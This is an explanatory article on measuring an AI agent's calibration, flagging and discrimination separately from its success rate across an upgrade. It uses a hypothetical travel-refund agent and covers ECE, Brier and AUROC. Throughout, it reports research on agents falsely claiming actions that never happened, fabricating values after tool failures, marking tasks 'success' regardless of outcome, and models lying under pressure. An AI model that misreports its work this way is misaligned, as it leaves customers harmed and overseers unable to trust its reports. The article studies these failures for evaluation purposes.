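# Measuring capability and calibration separately when an AI agent is upgraded

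## What do capability and calibration mean for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model (a program that produces text) together with the tools and software that let it carry out a task over several steps. Companies use agents to write code, search the web and answer customers. At the end of a task, the agent usually reports the result, for example that a refund is on its way or that it couldn't find a booking. Some agents also give a number for how likely they are to be right.

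Capability is how often the agent completes its tasks correctly. Calibration is how closely the agent's stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. Both can change in an upgrade, when a company replaces the agent's model, its prompt (the standing instructions) or its software with a newer version. The new version may complete more tasks but be worse at recognising the ones it got wrong, which a team will miss if it only counts completed tasks.

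### The usual test

Most teams nevertheless count completed tasks. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes the routine. The team writes a fixed set of tasks, each with a criterion for success. The agent attempts every task, often several times, because its behaviour varies between attempts. A grader, which may be code, another language model or a person, then scores each attempt. The agent's closing message is not enough to show success. If a flight-booking agent says it has booked the flight, the grader looks for the reservation in the database.

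The published test closest to the example below is *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024). A language model plays a customer with a request about an order or a flight, and the agent under test talks to it and calls the shop's or airline's tools. A program then compares the final database with the one state that the company's policy and the customer's wishes allow, and checks that the agent told the customer what they needed to know. An agent can pass this check even if it breaks the policy, for example by booking a return without asking the customer to confirm.

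Evaluations of AI agents normally report one figure, the average success rate. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that this figure does not distinguish an agent that fails on one recognisable kind of task from one that may fail on any task. A company can give the tasks the first agent fails on to its staff, but it cannot tell where staff are needed with the second unless that agent gives some sign of which results need checking.

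### A support agent

A hypothetical travel company is about to upgrade the AI agent that issues its refunds and changes its bookings. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the booking, checks the policy and calls the payment or booking tool. It then writes a closing message and records a confidence between 0 and 1 that only the company sees. Staff check a case only if the confidence is below 0.80 or the agent reports a problem in its closing message.

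If the agent handles 90 of 100 refund requests correctly, its *capability* on those requests is a success rate of 90%.

An AI agent's *confidence* is its own estimate of the probability that it will succeed, or has succeeded. A confidence of 0.95 in a changed booking means the agent estimates a 19 in 20 chance that the change is right. Evaluators can obtain this number in several ways, the simplest of which is to ask the agent for it. Confidence is one part of the agent's *self-assessment*, which also includes warnings, requests for help and reports of failure.

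*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and observed success rate. Of 100 cases to which the agent gives 0.80, about 80 should turn out right. If only 60 do, the agent is overconfident. If 95 do, it is underconfident, and the company may be paying staff to check good work. A single case can't show this, since even a well-calibrated agent will get about one in five of its 0.80 refunds wrong. The gap between confidence and success can be large. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), agents built on a GPT model finished a set of programming tasks and then put their chance of success at 73% on average, but they had solved 35% of the tasks.

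*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates the agent's successes from its failures. If the agent tends to give correct refunds a confidence of 0.9 and incorrect ones 0.6, staff can check the low-confidence cases first, even if neither number is accurate as a probability.

A *flag* is any signal from the agent that a result needs checking. Here a confidence of 0.72 is a flag, and so is a message that the booking system did not respond. An *unflagged failure* is a wrong result that the agent delivers without a flag. For example, the payment tool times out, but the agent tells the customer that the money is on its way and records a confidence of 0.93. The case closes, and the customer is the first to discover the error.

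### Ten runs

Simple arithmetic shows how calibration differs from discrimination, though the two sound similar. Suppose two agents handle the same ten cases, and both get the same seven right and the other three wrong.

| | Confidence on the seven successes | Confidence on the three failures | Average confidence | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 70% |
| Agent B | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 70% |

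Agent A is perfectly calibrated on these ten runs because it gave each a 70% chance of success and succeeded in seven. But its scores can't help staff find the three failures, since every run has the same score. Staff check all ten runs if the threshold is 0.80 and none if it is 0.65.

Agent B discriminates perfectly, because in all 21 possible pairs of one success and one failure, the success has the higher number. A threshold of 0.95 would send staff exactly the three failures. But the company's threshold is 0.80, so all ten cases pass and three customers get a wrong result that nobody reviewed. The 0.90 is far too high as a probability, because none of the runs that received it succeeded.

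*Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) makes the same argument with just two answers, one right and one wrong. Confidence of 0.5 on both is calibrated and blind; 0.99 on the right one and 0.9 on the wrong one ranks them perfectly and is far too high. Agent A's trick also works at any scale. As *CALIBER* (2026) points out, a model that always states its average accuracy can look well calibrated while giving no hint of which answers are likely to be wrong. (Ten runs are enough for the arithmetic and nothing more. An agent with a true success rate of 70% gets exactly seven out of ten only about 27% of the time.)

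Agent B's defect seems easier to repair. With a record of past outcomes, the company can move the threshold or convert the agent's scores into realistic probabilities. Neither would help with Agent A, because it gives 0.70 to every task, whether it succeeds or fails. Both repairs assume that a given score keeps corresponding to the same success rate. If an upgraded Agent B gives 0.97 to its failures, they will all pass a threshold of 0.95, even though the agent ranks its successes above its failures as well as before.

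Real agents often resemble Agent B, but with a much weaker ranking. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) compared three ways of prompting agents for confidence, and the stated confidence exceeded the success rate under all three. The scores were useful for ranking but needed correction before they could be used as probabilities. Medical software that estimates patients' risks has the same problem. *Calibration*, an article on such software, notes that estimates can be too high for every patient even where discrimination is good, and that systematic reviews have found that researchers check calibration far less often than discrimination.

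### Consistency, honesty and caution

An agent is consistent if it gets the same result each time it repeats a task. Two similarly named measures describe repeated attempts. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and the second, pass^k, is the chance that all k succeed. They are equal for a single attempt. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds on 75% of attempts. Over three attempts, it has about a 42% chance of succeeding every time (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75) and about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once.

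Either figure can be estimated from a record of attempts by counting combinations. If the ten runs above had all been attempts at one task, there would be 120 ways to pick three of them. Of these, 35 would contain only successes, so pass^3 would be 35/120, or 29%. Only one would contain only failures, so pass@3 would be 119/120, or 99%. A full test does this for each task and averages the results.

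Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, so it suits a programmer who can try several solutions and keep the one that works. Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed, for work like a travel company's customer service, where every customer with the same request has to be treated correctly. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, solved about 61% of their retail tasks on a single attempt, but its pass^8 was only about 25%.

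Neither figure involves the agent's reported confidence. An agent that fails a task every time is fully consistent on it, under the definition in Princeton University's *Methodology*, which documents the metrics that Rabanser and colleagues use. If it reports 0.95 confidence of success each time, it is also about as badly calibrated as an agent can be. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts at a task and reports 0.50 is inconsistent but well calibrated. Inconsistency makes the usual test of one run per task harder to interpret. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 runs on a set of programming tasks. The success rate based on one run per task shifted by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they used, so a two-point gain after an upgrade may be due to chance.

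Honesty is saying what one believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures it separately from accuracy, which is whether those beliefs are true. The researchers asked a model a factual question several times in neutral terms and treated a consistent answer as its belief. Separately, they gave the model a reason to say something else, and counted a lie whenever its statement differed from that belief. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60).

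Calibration compares the agent's stated confidence with the outcomes, whether or not the agent believes the number it states. The support agent may honestly report 0.95 and still be miscalibrated because it is right only 60% of the time. Conversely, an agent instructed to write 0.90 on every case, whatever its own estimate, is calibrated if it succeeds on 90% of them. The customer with the missing refund is affected the same way whether the agent was mistaken or lying, but the team will want to know which it was when it looks for the cause, since the remedies are probably different.

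Caution means flagging a lot of cases. It is the easiest of the three to mistake for good calibration, because an agent that flags everything never produces an unflagged failure, but such an agent doesn't save anyone any work. If the travel company raises its threshold from 0.80 to 0.95, the agent will flag more cases, but its calibration won't change.

A success rate alone hides important differences in caution. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on short factual questions, not agent tasks. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%, which makes the older model look slightly better. But o4-mini declined to answer only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while the newer model declined 52% and got 26% wrong. Of the questions each model did answer, o4-mini got about 24% right and gpt-5-thinking-mini about 46%. These results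 are consistent with the newer model declining mostly questions it would have got wrong, but they can't establish calibration without stated confidences.

A test made up entirely of failures tends to favour caution. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 tasks in which a tool had visibly failed, and recorded how often the reply claimed success anyway. They also scored usefulness and unnecessary refusals, so that blanket refusal would not count as reliability. Requiring the model to fill in four fields (status, evidence, limitation, next action) cut false claims of success from 22.8% to 0.8%, and useful replies became more common. But the tool had failed in every task, so the experiment does not show whether the same four fields would make a model cast doubt on work it had done correctly.

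### Flags without numbers

Many agents never state a numerical confidence. Instead, they flag doubt by saying "I could not verify this", asking the customer a question, or handing the case to a person. Calibration matters for these agents too, because closing a case without a flag amounts to claiming success. We can measure how often that claim is true, just as we can measure how often an agent succeeds when it states a confidence of 0.80.

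*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analyzes 9,876 customer-service runs on τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, of which 1,730 failed. In 36% of the failures, the agent's last message claimed an action that had not happened, such as a refund that the database had no record of. In 44%, the agent handed over or admitted that it was stuck, and the remaining 20% or so were unclear.

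These counts give a rough estimate of how often the agent was right when it said a task was done. If we assume that every successful run ended with a claim of success, and exclude the unclear failures, the claim was true about 93% of the time. It deserved considerably more trust in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently and the claim was true more than 99% of the time, than in the airline tasks, where it was true about 89% of the time.

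A statement in words can also be as uninformative as Agent A's 0.70. On a second benchmark, AppWorld, agents end a task by writing "success" or "fail" into a database. Advani had to leave out two of the four agent designs because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of what had happened.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that after a tool failed, agents stated a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. Adding one sentence that gave the agent a named failure state to report reduced this roughly tenfold and put a fixed phrase in the output that software can search for. Almost all the fabrications occurred when the tool's reply did not declare the failure; agents that received an explicit error reported it honestly. Zhu and colleagues found a 22.8% rate of false claims even after visible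 failures, but the wording of the requests may explain the difference. In the three models for which they break the figure down, false claims were close to zero under neutral wording and reached 85% when the request forced a choice between answers.

Searching closing messages for admissions of failure is a reasonable but imperfect way for the travel company to collect flags. Advani sorted his failures with similar phrase patterns, and a human reader agreed with the label in 91.5% of 200 checked cases. A fifth of the messages were unclear because they matched both kinds of phrase or neither. The company will need a rule for such cases, such as a message that announces a refund and then hands the customer over to a colleague.

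## Why can an agent with a higher success rate be less reliable?

A wrong refund gets past the travel company's staff only when the agent makes a mistake and doesn't flag it. An upgrade that raises the success rate reduces the number of mistakes, but if the new version also flags a much smaller share of them, more wrong refunds may reach customers than before.

Call the success rate *a* and the share of failures that the agent flags *f*. If staff catch every flagged failure, then

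unflagged failure rate = (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)

Suppose the old version of the support agent succeeds on 80% of cases and flags 75% of its failures, while the new one succeeds on 90% and flags 30%. Over 1,000 cases:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 800 | 900 |
| Flagged failures | 150 | 30 |
| Unflagged failures | 50 | 70 |
| End-to-end reliability | 95% | 93% |

End-to-end reliability is the share of cases where the result is either right or flagged for checking. The new version makes half as many mistakes, but 20 more customers in every thousand get a wrong result that nobody reviewed.

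### The break-even

The new version has 100 failures and can leave at most 50 of them unflagged if it is to match the old one, so it must flag at least half. For any pair of versions, the new one has to flag at least this share of its failures:

*f*(new) = 1 − (1 − *a*(old))(1 − *f*(old)) / (1 − *a*(new))

If an upgrade halves the failures, the share that goes unflagged can therefore double before customers are worse off. Here that share nearly tripled, from 25% to 70%. The share of failures that a new version must flag to leave customers no worse off falls quickly as its success rate rises, from two-thirds at 85% success to three-eighths at 92%.

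A drop in *f* is not a bad sign in itself. Suppose the upgrade did nothing except repair 100 of the 150 failures that the old version used to flag, perhaps because it now copes with error messages from the payment tool. That leaves 50 flagged and 50 unflagged failures. The share flagged has fallen from 75% to 50%, and the same 50 customers are affected as before. Below 50%, repairs alone can't explain the drop. At 30%, at least 20 of the unflagged failures must be new, either because the agent has stopped flagging them or because the old version got those cases right. (This assumes that both versions handle the same cases and ignores variation between runs.)

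Worse calibration is one way to lose flags, because failures that used to score below the company's threshold may now score above it.

A high enough success rate can partly make up for poor calibration, because the unflagged failure rate can never be higher than the failure rate. Once the new version succeeds on more than 95% of cases, its unflagged failure rate is lower than the old version's even if it never flags anything. But 40 or 50 unreviewed mistakes per thousand may still be too many. In *New Paper*, a blog post about their study of agent reliability, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think an agent working alone on high-stakes tasks would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999% before the nature of its failures stopped mattering. They do not think agents are on track to get there, because they expect the step from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as the step from 90% to 99%. The travel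 company might accept a lower success rate on seat changes than on large refunds.

### False alarms and cost

The analysis so far has ignored the time staff spend checking flagged results, which in practice include some correct ones. If *g* is the share of successes that the agent flags, staff check (1 − *a*)*f* + *ag* of all cases.

Suppose both versions flag 10% of their successes. The old version then sends staff 150 failures and 80 false alarms per thousand cases, or 230 checks. The new one sends 30 failures and 90 false alarms, or 120 checks. The upgrade nearly halves the number of checks, but staff now find a mistake in only one check in four, compared with about two in three before.

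If a check costs *k* and an unflagged failure costs *m*, the average cost per case is

cost = *k*[(1 − *a*)*f* + *ag*] + *m*(1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)

Take a check to cost $5. The table gives the cost of 1,000 cases for two values of *m*.

| | Checks | Unflagged failures | Cost if *m* = $25 | Cost if *m* = $60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 230 | 50 | $2,400 | $4,150 |
| New version | 120 | 70 | $2,350 | $4,800 |

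The upgrade saves 110 checks and adds 20 unflagged failures, so it saves money if an unflagged failure costs less than $27.50, or 5.5 times as much as a check. This calculation leaves out the time staff spend repairing the failures they catch. Including it would favour the new version, since staff catch 30 failures instead of 150. The calculation also leaves out anything the company wouldn't put a price on, which probably includes stranding a customer at an airport.

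If the agent has a probability *p* of being right, a check is worthwhile when the expected loss from a mistake, (1 − *p*)*m*, is more than the cost of the check, *k*, or equivalently when *p* is below 1 − *k*/*m*. With a $5 check and a $25 mistake, that threshold is 0.80, which the company already uses. But the threshold only works if the agent's confidence is accurate. Suppose the agent gives 0.90 to cases that it gets right 60% of the time. Staff would skip the $5 check on each of these cases, even though it would prevent an expected loss of $10.

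Raising the threshold until the new version flags half its failures will increase *f*, but it will also increase *g*, by an amount that depends on discrimination. If the agent's confidence were lower on every failure than on every success, it could flag half its failures with 50 checks per thousand cases. If confidence carried no information, good and bad results would be flagged at the same rate, and catching half the failures would mean checking 500 of every thousand cases. Some agents are close to the second situation. On one of the two benchmarks that Rabanser and colleagues used, confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance for most of the 14 models.

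### A separate checker

One objection is that the flag doesn't have to come from the agent. The company could instead have other software check the results, for example by comparing each closing message with the payment records. This objection is right as far as the formula goes, because *f* is the share of failures flagged by any source.

If the company keeps the agent's flags and adds a checker that catches a share *v* of the failures the agent didn't flag, the unflagged failure rate becomes (1 − *a*)(1 − *f*)(1 − *v*). To bring the new version from 7% back to 5%, *v* must be two-sevenths, or about 29%.

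*v* is the share of unflagged failures that the checker catches, which can be lower than its overall detection rate. The new version flags 30 of its 100 failures. If a checker catches 50 of the 100, including half of the flagged failures and half of the unflagged ones, 35 unflagged failures remain. If its 50 include all 30 flagged failures, it catches only 20 of the 70 unflagged ones, and 50 remain, which is the break-even point. The overlap between what the checker catches and what the agent flags is likely to be large when the checker is a similar language model reading the same conversation, because whatever misled the agent may also mislead the checker.

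Checking the agent's claims against the database is more likely to find what the agent missed. In 36% of the customer-service failures that Advani analysed, the agent claimed to have taken an action that never happened, and a program with access to the records could catch those false claims. It could not catch a refund that went through against company policy unless someone had also written the policy into the program. Such a checker can replace self-assessment for the facts it can look up. For everything else, the company still depends on the agent's self-assessment or on another fallible judge, and every checker adds some false alarms.

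### When staff miss a flagged failure

The formula assumed that people catch whatever the agent flags. If they catch only a share *h* of it, the rate of failures that reach customers is

(1 − *a*)(1 − *fh*)

The upgrade compares better when staff miss some flagged failures, because the old version relies more on staff to catch its mistakes. With *h* at 0.8, 8.0% of cases reach the customer wrong under the old version and 7.6% under the new one. The two are equal when staff catch five-sixths of flagged failures, and the new version does better when they catch fewer. If staff catch only two-thirds, the new version can match the old one without flagging anything.

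*Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) gives some evidence of how high *h* is likely to be. It reanalysed public data from experiments in which people made a judgement, saw an AI's advice and then gave a final answer. When the advice was wrong, 244 people judging art were right 51% of the time before seeing it and 34% afterwards. Another 223 participants, with an average of 15 years' experience in dermatology, fell from 51% to 44% on skin cases. These results suggest that showing people a wrong answer is a poor way to get it corrected, though the figures are probably too pessimistic for the travel company, where a flag warns staff that something may be wrong and they can look up the booking.

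Telling people to be more suspicious can also lead them to reject good advice. In the art experiment, the people who best resisted wrong advice tended to do worse on the 19 trials where the advice was right (a rank correlation of −0.42).

*h* may also change after an upgrade. With the new version, staff find nothing wrong in three out of four checks, so they may start to approve cases without looking closely. If they catch 90% of the old version's flagged failures but only 70% of the new one's, the rates are 6.5% and 7.9%, and the old version again has the lower rate.

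### When the failures move

After a few months, staff learn which tasks the agent tends to get wrong, such as group bookings, and they check those whether or not the agent has flagged them. In effect, this knowledge raises *f*. An upgrade can make that knowledge useless if the new agent fails on different tasks.

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor whose AI system predicts with 95% accuracy which patients will return to hospital. She has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

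In one experiment, online workers sorted 150 objects into defective and not defective with the help of an AI that was right 80% of the time. For each object, a worker could accept the AI's label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 if it was wrong, or do the work unaided for no gain or loss. Accepting every label would have earned nothing on average, so workers could make money only by learning where the AI went wrong, for example on blue squares. After 75 objects, the researchers switched to a version that was right 85% of the time. For one group, its errors followed the same pattern as before. For a second group, the errors covered only part of the old pattern, such as small blue squares, and for a third they included new kinds of object. The third group did worse than workers whose AI had not been updated, even though its own AI was more accurate. Workers did better when the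 update introduced no new errors.

A worker who knows exactly which fifth of the objects the old AI gets wrong, and accepts its answers on the rest, earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. In the worst case, if all the errors of the 85% version fall among objects the worker has learned to accept, a worker who keeps accepting the same objects earns an average of 0.2 cents (0.65 × 4 − 0.15 × 16).

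Bansal and colleagues measure this with a *compatibility score*, the share of the old version's successes that the new version also gets right. The support agent's success rates alone don't determine its score, which is 100% if the old version also got all 100 of the new version's failures wrong, and 87.5% if it got them all right. In six comparisons of simple prediction programs, each trained first on 200 examples and then on 5,000, the score was between 40% and 76%, even though the second program always predicted better.

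The study is old and the game artificial, and the third group's results settled down again once the workers had learned the new pattern. The damage depends on how long workers take to learn it. Part of Liu's reanalysis gives some idea of this, though the AI in it got worse instead of being upgraded. Participants solved 30 chess problems with an AI whose quality dropped from 80% to 20% after the twentieth problem. They chose good moves 70% of the time before the drop, 21% over the next five problems, and 33% over the last five. The moves they chose before seeing the AI's advice did not get comparably worse, so the loss came from following the AI.

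Recovery was slow even after a drastic change, and a smaller change may go unnoticed. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), 252 people searched for matches to Civil War portraits with one of two face-recognition models, which could change between searches without notice. When asked whether the model had changed since the last search, they were right 49% of the time. The newer model found 76% of matches by itself, compared with 54% for the old one, but the users' own decisions improved less. They recognised 63% of the true matches in front of them with the new model and 56% with the old one. When there was no true match among the results, they picked a false one about a quarter of the time with either model. Users gained from having more true matches to choose from, but they became no better at rejecting false ones.

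People may not be looking for a decline after an update. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites earlier work in which users often kept trusting a system after an update made it worse, and *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) suggests that some users will defer to a new version simply because it is the latest.

With enough feedback, people learn where a system fails. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) reports that when a system was confidently wrong on one type of question, users trusted it less on that type, and that as few as five such errors had a lasting effect. After brief exposure, people seem to judge a system by how many errors it makes. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. One, three or five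 attempts failed, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on a task that paid 50 cents if it succeeded. Their average bids fell from 27 to 24 to 21 cents as the number of errors increased, but did not differ significantly between those who saw errors on simple diagrams (23 cents) and those who saw them on complex ones (25 cents). If the travel company's staff react the same way, halving the failures will make them trust the new version more on all cases, including those it has started to get wrong.

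Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, prove a stronger result. Even if a new model gets everything right that the old one did, and more, there is always a way of choosing its tasks that gives people a lower success rate. In their example, one model can do only arithmetic. Another can also do multivariable calculus, but not the single-variable calculus that students learn first. A user gives the first model only arithmetic. The same user is impressed by the second model and gives it all their mathematics, including single-variable problems, which it gets wrong.

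To see whether this happens in practice, the researchers collected 18,972 judgements of how one answer from a model changed people's expectations of its other answers. They trained a program on those judgements and used it to predict how well people would choose tasks for eight models. GPT-4, the most capable, scored highest for users who would hand over a question if they thought the model had at least a 50% chance of getting it right. For users who required 99%, it scored lowest, but the scores were close (0.379 for GPT-4 and 0.392 for the best model). All eight models are now old, and a gap that small may not recur with newer ones, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are compared. A supervisor who watches the upgraded agent handle a difficult group booking may well conclude that nobody needs to check its single tickets.

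## How can calibration be measured without measuring capability again?

Suppose an agent records a confidence of 0.95 on every case, both before and after an upgrade that raises its success rate from 70% to 90%. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the most common measure of calibration, falls from 0.25 to 0.05, and its Brier score, another error measure, falls from about 0.27 to 0.09. Both improve only because the agent succeeds more often. It is no better at telling its successes from its failures, so a third measure, AUROC, stays at 0.5, which is chance.

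ECE is correct here, since 0.95 is a better description of an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. But the team already knew from the success rate that the agent had improved. To find out whether its self-assessment has also changed, they need a measure that doesn't change when only capability does.

*When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines that condition precisely. The agent's confidence on its successes has the same distribution as before the upgrade, and so does its confidence on its failures. Only the proportion of successes changes. Real upgrades never meet this condition exactly, but it can be used to test each measure.

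### Gaps between confidence and success

The travel company's support agent can supply the numbers. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that both versions only ever record 0.95 or 0.60, and that every flag comes from the company's threshold of 0.80. As before, the old version flags 75% of its failures and the new one 30%, and both flag 10% of their successes. Over 1,000 cases:

| | Cases at 0.95 | Correct | Cases at 0.60 | Correct |
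|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 770 | 720 (94%) | 230 | 80 (35%) |
| New version | 880 | 810 (92%) | 120 | 90 (75%) |

A *reliability diagram* plots each group as a point, with confidence along the bottom and success rate up the side. A perfectly calibrated agent's points lie on the diagonal. The old version has one point just below the diagonal at 0.95 and another far below it at 0.60. The new version gets 75% of its 0.60 cases right, so its point there is above the diagonal. The diagram shows where the agent's confidence is off, but not how many cases each point represents unless the counts are added.

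The *overconfidence gap* is the mean confidence minus the success rate. It is 0.870 − 0.800 = 0.070 for the old version and 0.908 − 0.900 = 0.008 for the new one. The new version's gap is small partly because its overconfidence at 0.95 and its underconfidence at 0.60 nearly cancel.

ECE prevents this by taking the size of the gap in each group before averaging:

ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |mean confidence in the group − success rate in the group|

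where *n* is the number of cases in the group and *N* the total. The old version's two groups contribute 0.012 and 0.058, for an ECE of 0.070. The new version's contribute 0.026 and 0.018, for an ECE of 0.044. By this measure the upgrade has improved calibration, even though the new version flags a much smaller share of its failures.

Yang and colleagues show that if an agent is overconfident in every group and only its capability changes, its ECE falls by the rise in its success rate multiplied by (1 − *μ*₁ + *μ*₀), where *μ*₁ is its mean confidence on successes and *μ*₀ its mean confidence on failures. If such an agent averages 0.9 on successes and 0.8 on failures, its ECE falls by 0.09 for every ten-percentage-point rise in its success rate.

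### Bins and small samples

Real confidence scores take more than two values, so evaluators sort them into bins, such as 0.80 to 0.90, and treat each bin as a group. The choice of bins affects the result. Putting all the new version's cases into one bin would lower its ECE from 0.044 to 0.008. Princeton University's documentation for its agent tests uses ten bins of equal width.

Narrower bins hide less miscalibration, but each contains fewer cases, so chance alone produces gaps between stated confidence and observed success rate. If an agent has exactly a 90% chance of being right whenever it says 0.90, its observed success rate over 20 such cases will differ from 90% by about 5 percentage points on average, compared with about 1 point over 500 cases. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so positive and negative gaps in different bins don't cancel, and a perfectly calibrated agent appears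 to be miscalibrated.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), Roelofs, Cain and colleagues simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, with 200 examples and 15 bins each time. Expected calibration error (ECE) consistently indicated a large error. With plenty of data and few bins, ECE can instead understate the error, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. Bins with equal numbers of cases gave less biased results than bins of equal width, and the best number of bins grew with the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives that this number grows with the cube root of the sample size, so a team needs about eight times as many cases to double the number of bins.

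Using the same bins and the same number of cases for both versions helps, but doesn't make the comparison fair. In a bin of 20 cases, chance produces an average gap between the true and observed success rates of 7 points when the true rate is 80% and 5 points when it is 90%. Even if both versions were perfectly calibrated, the more capable one would tend to have the lower ECE.

*V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) proves that an unbiased estimate of this kind of calibration error is impossible, even in the simplest setting. The paper's own method, which doesn't use bins, fits a recalibration (a correction from stated confidence to observed success rate) on part of the data and tests how much it helps on the rest. If the agent is already well calibrated, the recalibration has nothing to improve, so on average the estimate does not exceed the true error. The method can also report overconfidence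 and underconfidence separately.

### The Brier score

The Brier score needs no bins either:

Brier score = mean of (confidence − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A failure at 0.95 adds 0.9025 to the sum, while a failure at 0.60 adds only 0.36. An agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it believes, which makes the score hard to game. The old support agent scores 0.114 and the new one 0.090, so this measure also favours the upgrade.

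If an agent always states the same confidence *q* and succeeds at a rate *a*, its Brier score is *q*² + *a*(1 − 2*q*). At *q* = 0.95, each ten-percentage-point increase in its success rate lowers the score by 0.09. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that perfect calibration does not bring the score to zero. An agent that always states its true success rate scores 0.21 if that rate is 70% and 0.09 if it is 90%.

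In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a way to split the score into three parts, which *Beyond Confidence* (2026) applies to language models' self-assessments:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

- reliability = Σ (*n*/*N*) × (confidence − success rate in the group)²
- resolution = Σ (*n*/*N*) × (success rate in the group − *a*)²
- uncertainty = *a*(1 − *a*)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so lower is better in spite of the name. Resolution is high if the agent's low-confidence cases really do go wrong more often than its high-confidence ones. Uncertainty depends on the success rate and nothing else. (The split is exact when every case in a group has the same confidence, and approximate with bins.)

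| | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.015 | 0.061 | 0.160 | 0.114 |
| New version | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.090 | 0.090 |

The upgrade lowers uncertainty by 0.070, which more than accounts for the better score. Resolution has fallen almost to zero because the new version's low-confidence cases succeed nearly as often as its other cases.

The Brier score depends on raw accuracy, although Rabanser and colleagues use it as their headline measure of whether an agent's failures are predictable and describe their metrics as independent of accuracy. On their scale, which subtracts the Brier score from 1, the agent that always reports 95% confidence would rise from 0.73 to 0.91 if its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%.

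Dividing resolution by uncertainty, which it can never exceed, removes some, but not all, of the influence of capability. For the support agent, this ratio falls from 38% to 3%. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) uses a similar ratio from information theory, the share of the uncertainty about success that the agent's confidence removes. I calculate that the nearest equivalent for the two versions drops from 33% to 4%. Capability still has an effect: if the old version's success rate rose to 90% and nothing else changed, its ratio of resolution to uncertainty would fall from 38% to 28%. Psychologists have the same difficulty with people. *Measuring metacognitive performance* reports that even measures designed to allow for task performance still depend on it.

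### Ranking

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure:

AUROC = (pairs in which the success has the higher confidence + half the tied pairs) / all pairs

For the old version, 67.5% of pairs are in the right order and 30% are tied, so its AUROC is 0.825. The new version has 27% in the right order and 66% tied, which gives 0.60. Unlike ECE and the Brier score, AUROC shows that the agent has become worse at telling its successes from its failures.

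The treatment of ties matters because agents often repeat a few round numbers. Cacioli cites a study in which over 78% of stated confidences on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three values. The formula in Rabanser and colleagues' paper does not count tied pairs, though their online documentation counts each as half. Under the paper's formula, the new version would get 0.27, which looks far worse than chance, and an agent that always says 0.95 would get 0.

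AUROC does not measure how high the confidence scores are. Agent B in the ten-run example had a perfect AUROC, but its confidence scores on all three failures passed the company's threshold.

An agent can also get a good AUROC just by recognising which kinds of task are hard. If it gives 0.95 to every seat change and 0.60 to every group booking, it will rank its cases fairly well when group bookings fail more often, but its scores can't show which seat changes failed. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) therefore adds a *within-task* AUROC, which only compares successful and failed attempts at the same task. The agents in that study stated a confidence at every step. A predictor that used only the number of steps taken and the length of the agent's output reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86 in three environments. In two of them, it equalled or beat the stated confidence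 of an agent trained to predict its own failure.

### Accepting and rejecting results

A *risk–coverage curve* shows what happens as the company moves its threshold. Coverage is the share of results it accepts without a check, and risk is the error rate among them:

coverage = accepted results / all results

risk = failures among accepted results / accepted results

At the threshold of 0.80, the old version has a coverage of 77% and a risk of 6.5%, while the new version has a coverage of 88% and a risk of 8.0%. If the company accepts everything, the risk is 20% for the old version and 10% for the new one. The two curves cross at a coverage of about 79% if the company picks at random among cases with equal confidence. The old version's accepted results contain fewer errors than the new version's below that coverage and more above it.

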